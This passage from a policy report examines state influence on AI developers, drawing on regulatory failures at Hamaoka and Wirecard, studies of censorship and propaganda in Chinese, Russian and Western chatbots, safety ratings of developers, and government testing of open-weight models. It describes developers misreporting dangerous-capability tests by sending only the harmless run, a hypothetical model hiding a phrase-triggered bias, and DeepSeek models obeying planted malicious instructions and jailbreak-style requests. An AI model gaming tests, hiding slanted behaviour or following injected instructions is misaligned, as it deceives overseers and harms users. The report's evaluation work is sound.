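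Many investors took the ban as a sign that the accusations were false. BaFin had thus weakened journalists and short sellers, two groups of outside overseers, while relying on a third that could not do the job.

The government's enthusiasm for Wirecard may have influenced BaFin's mistakes, but nobody has proved it. Chancellor Angela Merkel raised the company's plans to enter the Chinese market during a visit to Beijing in September 2019, months after the first articles appeared. Her office later said she had not known of serious irregularities. Confusion about its powers could also explain BaFin's mistakes, since it supervised Wirecard's small bank but treated the parent as a technology company.

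The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed the case in November 2020. It found that BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in great detail, sometimes before taking action, which created a risk of political influence. BaFin also knew too little about which of its employees owned Wirecard shares. BaFin and the accounting panel disagreed about which should act on suspected fraud.

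However, ESMA, the outside overseer, had made its own mistake in February 2019, when it issued a favourable opinion on the short-selling ban. Its 2020 review covered the supervision of Wirecard's accounts, not the ban. An overseer outside the country may be free of national loyalties but still depend on information from the national regulator. The EU AI Office could have the same problem if it relied on a French institute's account of a Mistral model.

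Germany replaced BaFin's president and passed a reform law in 2021. BaFin can now investigate a company's accounts directly, and its employees can no longer trade in shares of the companies it supervises. The law also ended the private panel's role and made companies change their auditor after ten years. The reforms improved BaFin's access and authority more than its independence from the government, because the finance ministry still supervises it.

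### What carries over to AI

Fukushima and Wirecard both involved private companies, so a government cannot avoid the problem simply by owning no shares in its AI developer. Regulators protected these companies, or failed to question them, partly because officials had other reasons to want them to succeed or to avoid a scandal. Some government officials have similar reasons to support Mistral and Cohere. State ownership probably adds to the problem, but only by a fairly small amount in the American data.

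The Hamaoka method would also work for AI. A developer could run a dangerous-capability test 20 times, with different instructions and settings, and send the regulator only the run in which the model seemed harmless. The regulator should therefore choose the settings itself or ask for every run. This is easier with a model than with a nuclear plant, because an examiner with access can repeat the test in an afternoon. The examiner also needs to know about results from versions the company never released, and the regulator depends on records and employees for those.

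Separating the owner from the regulator seems worthwhile, given the telephone charges and the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa order. In Saudi Arabia, this would at least require different people to chair Humain and the data authority. The regulator would also need its own examiners and a way for employees to contact it without going through their managers.

The statistical methods carry over much less well. If state-owned AI developers had a serious violation in 6 per cent of years and private ones in 5 per cent, the difference would match the one Konisky and Teodoro found for high-priority breaches. By a standard formula, a researcher would need about 8,000 annual records from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The clean air data contained more than 49,000 annual records, while three state-owned AI developers would produce 15 in five years.

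Smaller failures might be frequent enough to count. Water regulators record missed tests as well as contaminated water, and an AI regulator could record late reports, refused requests for access and models changed without notice after testing. A few years of such records could show whether a state-owned developer was becoming less cooperative, though they would not measure the risk of a disaster.

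Harm from AI is also harder to attribute. Everyone knew which company ran the reactors at Fukushima, and Wirecard's missing money appeared in its own accounts. If somebody breaks into a hospital's network with the help of a model on a private computer, investigators may never learn which model it was. Even if they do, the attacker, the developer and the hospital, for its poor security, might all share the blame.

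Models change much faster than power plants. The review at Hamaoka lasted more than a decade, and the details of TEPCO's 2008 decision took nine years to reach the public, while Mistral replaced Large 3 with Large 4 after ten months. If an inquiry into a model took as long as the ones in Japan, hardly anyone would still be using the model when it ended, though the managers who released the model might still be running the company.

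## Tests of what the models say about their governments

Government demands about content are the easiest form of state control to study from outside, because anyone can ask a chatbot about the president, while an inquiry into a company can take a decade. Researchers have put many thousands of such questions to models. It is harder to tell from the answers whose interests a model serves. A model may avoid a question because a ministry required it, because its developer was nervous, or because much of its training text came from state media.

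### How a content demand enters a model

*Punished for a Prompt*, an article by the Russian science outlet T-invariant on Russia's draft AI law, describes three ways to comply if officials want a chatbot to stop discussing a certain novel.

The developer can remove every text about the novel from the training data before training starts. The model then learns nothing about the book, though it may generate a false plot when somebody asks for one. If the model already exists, the developer has to train it again, which is far too expensive for one novel.

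A cheaper option is to fine-tune the finished model. People mark its answers as good or bad, and further training makes the good ones more likely. The model has still learned about the novel, so a persistent user may get it to discuss the book.

The developer can also block outputs with a separate program that checks the model's answers and replaces forbidden ones with a standard message. T-invariant gives the example of Alice, Yandex's assistant. When users ask about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestseller caught up in Russia's campaign against LGBT themes, Alice usually replies that it doesn't know enough about the book. When they ask indirectly, Alice can begin a proper answer before the filter cuts it off. Of these methods, only a filter can keep up as Russia adds people and organisations to its lists of "foreign agents" and "undesirable" bodies.

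| Route | Cost of a change | Rough time needed | What a user notices | Stays in a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Very high once the model exists | Months | Ignorance or invented facts | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Moderate | Days or weeks | A fluent but slanted answer, or a refusal in varying words | Yes |
| Blocking outputs | Low | Hours or days | The same refusal again and again, or an error message | No |

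The last column matters for open-weight models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter restricts only the provider's own service, while a restriction in the model's parameters is copied along with the model.

A developer can also rewrite the instructions that its service adds to every conversation, or change which websites the chatbot searches. Either change is about as quick to make as adding a filter, and harder to notice because the answer still reads naturally.

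### Questions about Chinese politics

China makes the most explicit demand about what its models say, and researchers have studied those models most closely. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. The topics came from posts that censors had removed, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. They generally asked each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

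When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that lacked the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died a prisoner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM had error rates of about 8 per cent, no worse than the American models, so the evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on refusals.

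The difference might simply reflect gaps in the Chinese text that models learn from, since decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese internet. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese developers might also build more cautious products in general. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that people in China can discuss fairly openly. The Chinese models behaved much more like the American ones on these questions.

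Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They compared existing models at particular moments, and those models differ in many ways besides the law that applies to them. ChatGLM, for example, refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before China's rules took effect in August 2023. That is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university group, which may have made different choices anyway.

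Given China's registration test, the rules very likely have some effect. Pan and Xu may have underestimated that effect on ordinary users, because they accessed the models through a programming interface. When they tried the consumer versions by hand, some of these closed and deleted whole conversations.

Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating a political cause. They gave ten models the same request about China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, changing nothing else. Chinese models refused the version about China substantially more often than the others. General caution can't easily explain this, because a model that is cautious about protests should refuse about as often when the country is invented.

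The Chinese models also refused more often to help people organise than to express an opinion, even when the plan was a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research found the same priority among China's social media censors, who left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring crowds together. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused some criticism that could not have organised anybody. A company that fears punishment for allowing too much has little reason to avoid refusing harmless requests. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription on nearby rocks praises Mao Zedong.

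### A model that refuses nothing

A falling refusal rate is not necessarily progress. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several generations of Alibaba's small Qwen models 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese, on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. An AI model scored each answer from 1 (a neutral account) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

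| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

A test that counted only refusals would have ranked the newest of the three models as the freest. The same models gave neutral accounts of comparable American subjects, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University.

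Sixteen questions is a very small sample, and a single AI judge can be wrong. But human readers also classed 94 per cent of the Chinese-language answers they read from Qwen2.5-7B as propaganda. They classed none of the answers from GLM-4, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, as propaganda and found 88 per cent of them accurate. A developer's nationality therefore does not determine how its model answers.

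### GigaChat and YandexGPT

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study at Ghent University, included both of Russia's main models, GigaChat and YandexGPT. It analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. The models refused only 3.3 per cent of requests overall, but the two Russian models refused very often in Russian. They also refused more questions about people born in Russia than about anyone else.

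Noels and colleagues sorted the refusals by their wording. A refusal repeated word for word across different questions probably comes from a filter, while one whose wording varies probably comes from the model. GigaChat and YandexGPT both gave many repeated refusals, and YandexGPT also often refused in varying words.

The study also tried to measure silent omissions, counting one whenever a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. YandexGPT, Baidu's model and Anthropic's Claude omitted the most, but they also wrote shorter answers, which leave out more of everything. Because most of the models were Western, this measure also leans towards a Western view of who matters and why.

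Mistral refused more often than most Western models, and it refused most often in Arabic. If the French government had asked for protection from criticism at home, the refusals would probably be concentrated in French. The study included no model from Cohere or the Gulf states, so it cannot show how ALLaM or Falcon describes a ruling family.

### Whether the restriction is in GigaChat or around it

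An informal experiment in January 2025 suggests that GigaChat had learned about events it refused to discuss. Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* reports that GigaChat gave a standard refusal when a journalist asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. When the journalist asked about a photograph of a man in front of tanks, GigaChat described the protests, the army's violence and the civilian deaths. It refused again when the journalist asked how many people had died. A filter that looks for certain words would produce this pattern, but a model that had never learned about the massacre would not have described it.

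A similar case became public in August 2025, when a pro-war blogger and a propagandist at the state broadcaster RT complained that GigaChat was recommending critics of the government. According to Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’*, its suggestions included news outlets that Russia had banned and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison the year before. The independent outlet The Bell asked GigaChat a similar question, got similar recommendations and published them. A day later, it reported that GigaChat now recommended state news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti.

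Sberbank could hardly have retrained a large model in a day, so it probably changed a filter, an instruction or the list of sources. Nobody has shown that an official asked for the change. Sberbank had reason to make it without being asked, since GigaChat was part of Max, the messaging app the government was promoting as a national service. Meduza was one of the recommended outlets and so had an interest in the story, but anyone could have checked its report by asking GigaChat the same question.

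GigaChat's open weights allow a more direct check, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without Sberbank's filters. In one small informal test, the largest open version of GigaChat 3 received 21 politically sensitive questions about Russia. In Russian, it refused three and gave three answers with a pro-Russian slant. GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, which has no obligations to Moscow, also gave three slanted answers to the same questions in Russian. An open Qwen model gave slanted answers to 19 of 21 similar questions about China.

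The test is weak evidence on its own, because an AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, and small sets of questions can mislead. In a separate comparison using eight questions, Frank first found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored Chinese topics more than similar Western ones by 88 percentage points. With 32 questions, the difference shrank to nine points.

But together with the standard refusals and the overnight change, it is reasonable evidence that Sberbank has put most of its political restrictions in the service. The studies covered different versions of GigaChat, though, so the model may have changed in between. A researcher could settle this by putting the same questions on the same day to Sberbank's chatbot and to a downloaded copy of the version behind it.

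Whether a restriction comes from the model or from a filter matters little to most Russians, because they use the service. It matters more to a hospital or university that runs its own copy of the model, and to the institute that will test models for "traditional values" under Russia's new law. If the institute tested only the model, it could miss the filter that determines what the public reads.

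### American models and foreign rulers

A model can protect a government that has no authority over its developer. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports tests run in March 2026 by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post. The board asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising those in power, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

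On average, the models refused 14 per cent of the requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
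| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against President Trump on all five attempts but refused all five requests for one against Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince, who chairs Humain. The Saudi government does not supervise Anthropic, so these refusals must have another cause. The same results from ALLaM would therefore not prove Saudi control, although many people would take them as proof.

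Concern for the user is one possible explanation. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57 per cent of their stated reasons mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent in the permissive ones. But the Oversight Board rightly warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, and several models cited a policy against criticising any world leader but criticised other leaders. The researchers also wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, where the flyers would have been legal. Whatever the reason, a Saudi exile in Brisbane who wants to organise a demonstration gets less help than a British republican does.

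The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, and it tested the models without the extra filters that customers may encounter. But two of the models refused none of the requests, so a developer can evidently build a capable model without this pattern.

### State media without any order

Governments also influence models by publishing a great deal of text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was 24 per cent. Other people had copied the text across the web, and only 12 per cent of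 the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded only state websites would miss most of them.

To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 further on news that the Chinese government had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a smaller effect, so the scripting itself seems to contribute to the change.

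Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report on their companion site that human readers rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China than the English one in 75 per cent of pairs, without knowing which answer was which. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This comparison is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional.

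The effect may be stronger in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, estimates that such articles make up 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. A Uyghur speaker who asks a model about Xinjiang could therefore get the Chinese government's account, even if no Chinese official had any part in developing the model.

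Chatbots can also pick up state media by searching the web. A NATO research centre in Riga asked four AI applications 54 questions before and after Latvia's election of October 2026. According to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), 34.6 per cent of the answers in Russian cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4 per cent in Latvian. A citation does not mean that the chatbot agreed with the source.

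All this complicates the case against YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* suggests that Russian texts may shape YandexGPT more than they shape a multilingual model, and notes that this effect is hard to separate from deliberate moderation.

### Mistral and the Estonian propaganda test

Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (June 2026) reported on a new test from Estonia, but the headline overstates the test's findings.

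The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, gave 60 models 75 questions in English, Russian and Estonian. The questions covered 14 Russian narratives, such as the claim that Russia evacuated Ukrainian children for their own safety. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) explains that some questions were neutral, some contained a false assumption and some openly tried to extract misinformation. An answer scored 1 if it repeated Russia's claims and up to 5 if it resisted them.

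Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test* reports that Mistral's best model came 47th and that all four of its models scored below 40 per cent. Trabucchi notes that the study does not show that Mistral spreads disinformation deliberately or that a foreign power influences it.

State direction is an unlikely explanation, because France supports Ukraine and has no reason to want its national model to repeat the Kremlin's account of the war. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* cites a separate study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which Mistral had a misinformation rate of nearly 37 per cent. Weak safety work would explain both results, because a model with little training in challenging false assumptions will accept them whatever their source.

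Mistral replied that the institute had tested the raw models, and that Mistral's own product has filters against dubious sources. That may well be true, but a ministry that chose Mistral to run the model on its own computers would have to build such filters itself. Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, thinks commercial models are generally more robust than open ones.

The ranking has weaknesses. The judge was a Claude model, and Claude models took the top places. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian volunteer group that counters propaganda, had checked the judge's work, which reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it. The models also had no access to web search, which many people's chatbots now use. The Institute of the Estonian Language publishes its data on its leaderboard site, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, so a sceptic could have another judge rescore the answers.

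One of Alibaba's Qwen models did almost as well as the leading models. But the smaller Qwen models in Frank's study repeated the Chinese government's line on nearly everything, so a model's resistance to one government's propaganda is weak evidence that its developer is independent of its own government.

### From answers to loyalty

Readers of these studies often draw conclusions about loyalty that refusal counts can't support, because a model that answered every question with the government's official version would have no refusals. The Ghent study, by Noels and colleagues, found the most refusals in Russian models. Res Publica, a Lithuanian site, took this to show that Russian models have the highest level of political censorship in the world, above even the Chinese ones.

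Answers that embarrass a government don't prove that a model's developer is independent of it. Sberbank's GigaChat recommended Navalny while the Russian state held a majority of the bank's shares, most likely because nobody had thought to block that answer.

Refusals attract so much attention partly because they are easy to count. The Oversight Board's automatic classifiers matched human reviewers on 97 per cent of answers when they only had to separate refusals from compliance. When Frank used AI judges to sort answers into eight finer categories, including evasion and partial accuracy, their labels matched a human's only 54 to 57 per cent of the time.

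Researchers can detect slanted history fairly easily, because they know what happened in 1989 and can ask about it. Advice is harder to check. If a shopkeeper asks whether to appeal against a fine, a model that has learned to discourage complaints about the authorities might reply that appeals are slow and rarely succeed. The shopkeeper would then pay the fine, with no reason to suspect the advice was slanted. Similarly, a model that ranks complaints by urgency for a ministry could place those against senior officials slightly lower on the list without refusing a request or making a false statement.

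A short test would probably miss this. If a model favoured an official in one case out of 50, a tester with 21 suitable cases would see no example about 65 per cent of the time (0.98^21 ≈ 0.65). With 145 cases, that chance falls to about 5 per cent, but a single suspicious answer would still look like an ordinary mistake. Liu and colleagues' method would work better. A tester could submit hundreds of pairs of complaints that differ only in whether the accused is a minister's brother or a plumber, and compare the rankings.

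This would also fail if the model showed favour only under special conditions, such as when a prompt contained a particular phrase. Outsiders can't try every phrase, so they would probably need the company's training records or an employee who knew about the rule to find it.

### What would count as evidence of public alignment

Published rules for a model's behaviour would be a good start if they are specific enough to test. For example, a developer could promise that its model will base medical answers on the evidence and tell the user when official advice differs. A doctor could check in an hour whether the model does this. A promise to respect national values is almost impossible to break, because the developer or the government decides afterwards what it meant.

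Publishing the rules for a model proves little by itself about whom the model serves. China's published rules require loyalty to the state's values. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, yet Claude Sonnet 4 treated Trump and the Saudi Crown Prince very differently. Because Anthropic has stated that aim, however, outsiders can call the difference a fault and ask the company to correct it.

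The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers, and how the companies responded. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about requests to remove content. The Board also wants companies to tell users when a law or government request has affected an answer. OpenAI planned notices about legal restrictions for the public version of ChatGPT in the Emirates, and such notices are at least as necessary in the version for Emirati officials. Informal pressure would be the hardest to capture in these disclosures.

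Independent tests should concentrate on questions where the government's position and the public's interest differ. Specialists would write down what a good answer contains before they see any model's reply. They would ask in both the national language and English, test the service the public uses as well as any downloadable version, and repeat the questions after each update. For Mistral, they might ask in French about police violence in France or the safety record of French nuclear plants, and compare the answers with those to the same questions about Germany.

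The most convincing evidence that a developer can resist some pressure would be if its model accurately criticised a minister, the minister objected in public, and the model still gave the same answer a month later. After a similar complaint in August 2025, GigaChat's answers changed within a day.

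## Outside ratings and tests of safety practice

Outsiders cannot watch a developer's engineers decide whether a model is safe to release, but they can judge that decision by grading what the company has published about its safety work or by obtaining the model and testing it. Neither method needs the national government's help, which matters when that government owns the developer or has promised voters that the company will succeed.

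### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) grades nine developers and ranks Mistral last. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

1. Its staff collected public evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI did not answer.
2. Seven outside experts read the evidence. They gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight an indicator deserved.
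3. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas and then averaged the six areas. An A+ counts as 4.3 and an F as 0.

| Area | Anthropic | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | F | F |
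| Information sharing | B+ | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 (C+) | 0.65 (F) | 0.47 (F) | 0.33 (F) |

The reviewers found almost nothing to assess in Mistral's testing. The evidence they received on its Large 3 model contained no published tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Mistral also had no safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company watches for and what it will do if a model reaches them. Mistral did poorly on standard safety tests and showed little sign of planning for systems that people might lose control of. It had published no whistleblowing policy, and some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in its governance.

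Mistral's best grade was for information sharing, although it published neither the standing instructions its chatbot receives nor a description of how its models should behave. The institute also judged that, of the nine companies, Mistral was the most dismissive of the risks of frontier AI.

DeepSeek has similar gaps. xAI has published a safety framework and some test results, but one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in the tests, and the company failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. An F can therefore reflect harm that others have documented, as it partly did for xAI, or a lack of material to review, as it mostly did for Mistral.

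Anthropic led with the most detailed framework, but the reviewers criticised the company for having no independent audit and for withdrawing a promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous.

The order at the bottom of the table means little. Suppose four reviewers graded each of the six areas. If one of them raised a single grade for Mistral from F (0) to D (1), Mistral's overall score would rise by 1 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.04. Four such changes would lift Mistral above DeepSeek. The gap between Mistral and Anthropic is far too large to be explained by a few changed grades.

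### Whether protection explains the grade

The index gives little support to the idea that Mistral neglects safety because the French state protects it. xAI also failed, though it competes at home with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and so did DeepSeek, which has about as many domestic rivals. Mistral is the only one of the nine developers that is its country's sole frontier developer, so the table can't be used to separate the effect of protection from everything else that is unusual about Mistral.

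Mistral's size is one such factor, since a small company has fewer people to spare for writing long safety reports. Its projected revenue for 2026 is about a tenth of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. But China's Z.ai, which is also far smaller than the leaders, scored 0.88. Z.ai publishes its models' weights too, as DeepSeek does, yet the two Chinese companies' scores are further apart than DeepSeek's and Mistral's.

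According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral explained its rating by saying that the index penalises open developers, whose customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. The company added that it is also risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One rewards companies that stop customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer can hardly do once it has published the weights. However, a company that plans to publish a model's weights can still test it for dangerous capabilities beforehand and publish the results, and it has more reason to do so because it cannot take the model back.

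The index also rewards disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that did not. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a grade by giving reviewers something to credit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. The summer edition was too early to cover the start of the EU AI Office's enforcement powers in August or Mistral's arrangement for outside testing of Large 4 in October.

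The institute that publishes the index has its own views on AI risk. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company that thinks these fears are exaggerated will lose credit on both, however carefully it tests its products.

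This bias probably doesn't account for Mistral's result. Even if the existential risk area is excluded, Mistral has an F in four of the remaining five. The institute says it aims to put reputational pressure on companies, and it is fair to ask a company that wants hospitals and ministries as customers to show its test results.

### Two other ratings

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run a rating that is not tied to a campaign. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, from training data to reports of misuse. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 points. Mistral was also in the bottom group, having lost 37 points since 2024, more than two-thirds of its earlier score.

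Part of that fall comes from changes in the method. Mistral wrote its own transparency report in 2024, but the researchers wrote it in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. The researchers had also made several indicators stricter. But Anthropic stopped writing its own report in the same year and lost only five points, so Mistral's fall probably also reflects a real lack of published information. A company can publish its models' weights and still score high, as IBM did with 95.

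The French non-profit SaferAI has graded companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to the 12 frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had promised frameworks at Seoul but had not published them. Canada's Cohere had published one, which came last with 8 per cent. G42 came third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI.

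| Developer | Domestic rivals | Future of Life Institute (out of 4.3) | Stanford CRFM (out of 100) | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several | 2.66 | Middle group | 34% |
| xAI | Several | 0.65 | 14 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Several | 0.47 | 32 | No framework |
| Mistral | None of similar size | 0.33 | Bottom group | Promised, not published |
| Cohere | None of similar size | Not rated | Not rated | 8% |
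| G42 | Technology Innovation Institute | Not rated | Not rated | 24% |
| Sberbank | Yandex | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Humain | None of similar size | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

If state protection made developers careless, G42 should score lower than Cohere, which private investors own, but it does not. Still, G42's high score is not reassuring, because Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework it then graded. Governance was G42's best category, and only Anthropic scored higher on it. But a framework can list committees and reporting lines without showing whether anyone would overrule G42's chair, who is also the president's brother and national security adviser.

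A company may also fail to follow its own framework. xAI promised to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that would have contained them. Conversely, a company that tests its models well but puts little in writing would score badly.

The most serious gap in the table is the two empty rows at the bottom, for Russia and Saudi Arabia, where state control over the developer is strongest. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly from a public ranking of model performance, with at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. This is a sensible way to find the most powerful models, but it leaves out any state-owned developer with a mediocre model, even if millions of people have to use that model.

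### The sample that would be needed

The index could test whether protection harms safety if it covered enough companies. Its nine scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given difference between sole developers and developers with rivals, a rough formula is:

companies in each group ≈ 16 × (0.85 ÷ difference)²

Detecting a difference of one full grade, such as a C instead of a B, between sole developers and others would require about 12 of each. Detecting half a grade would require about 46 of each, and far fewer exist. CNAS found only 21 government-backed projects that train a model from scratch.

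Even 12 sole developers and 12 others would not be enough if the sole developers were all small and the others all large. Researchers would have to compare companies of similar size that release their models in similar ways, and would need the same evidence about each company, including tests the companies have not published.

It may be more practical to follow the same companies over time. South Korea is dropping teams from its national contest until two remain, so a researcher could check whether the surviving teams publish less about safety as their rivals are eliminated. DeepSeek took its first state money around when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and later editions will show whether DeepSeek's grade changes. A similar change at several companies would be stronger evidence than a change at one, which could have many causes.

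### Testing without the developer's permission

Ratings that rely on documents are only as good as the documents. If a model is open-weight, a tester can do without them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing institute, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of the company's published results to check its setup. It then gave the model nine tests it had committed to in advance, including two that are not fully public.

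DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at about eight months. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on a well-known public programming test, close to the 79 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

A tester with its own copy of DeepSeek's model can choose the questions, which is useful even if nobody suspects the company of fraud. A company naturally reports the tests on which it does well. Chubu Electric's regulator, for example, spent a decade looking at calculations that the company had selected.

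An earlier evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, looked at safety more directly. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. As an agent carrying out tasks for a user, it was also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert it.

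A ministry considering giving such an agent access to its email would want to know this, and could have learned it without any information from DeepSeek or the Chinese government.

The July assessment of Kimi K3 was more constrained by the developer's choices. The British and American institutes published it four days before Moonshot's promised release of the weights, so they had to test a hosted version. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting arrangement limited them to a selection of tests, all on computer attacks. They found that Kimi K3 outperformed the previous best open model, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that its overall score rests on a single set of 41 tasks and so has a wide margin of error.

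The British institute planned to test Kimi K3 again and more fully once it could download the weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It had already tested two other Chinese open-weight models and found them four to seven months behind the best closed models at attacking computer networks, compared with six to ten months during most of 2025. The models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

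Sole developers may not get this attention. AISI picked those two models because each was a candidate for the most capable open model in this field, and by that standard it would not pick Falcon or GigaChat. Mistral's Large 4, which the company advertises for its cybersecurity skills, is a much more likely choice.

### What a downloaded copy leaves out

Outsiders can use a model's weights to test how that finished model behaves. The weights don't include the versions the company rejected, the tests it ran on them, or the more capable model its staff may already be using. The danger can begin with that internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. Foreign institutes can't download a model that Sberbank or Humain hasn't released.

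Testing a model also reveals little about how the company trained it. If ALLaM avoided a subject, a tester with a copy of the model could detect the habit but not the instruction an evaluator had followed that led to it. Wan and colleagues found that companies are especially secretive about their training data and computing power, so published information rarely fills this gap.

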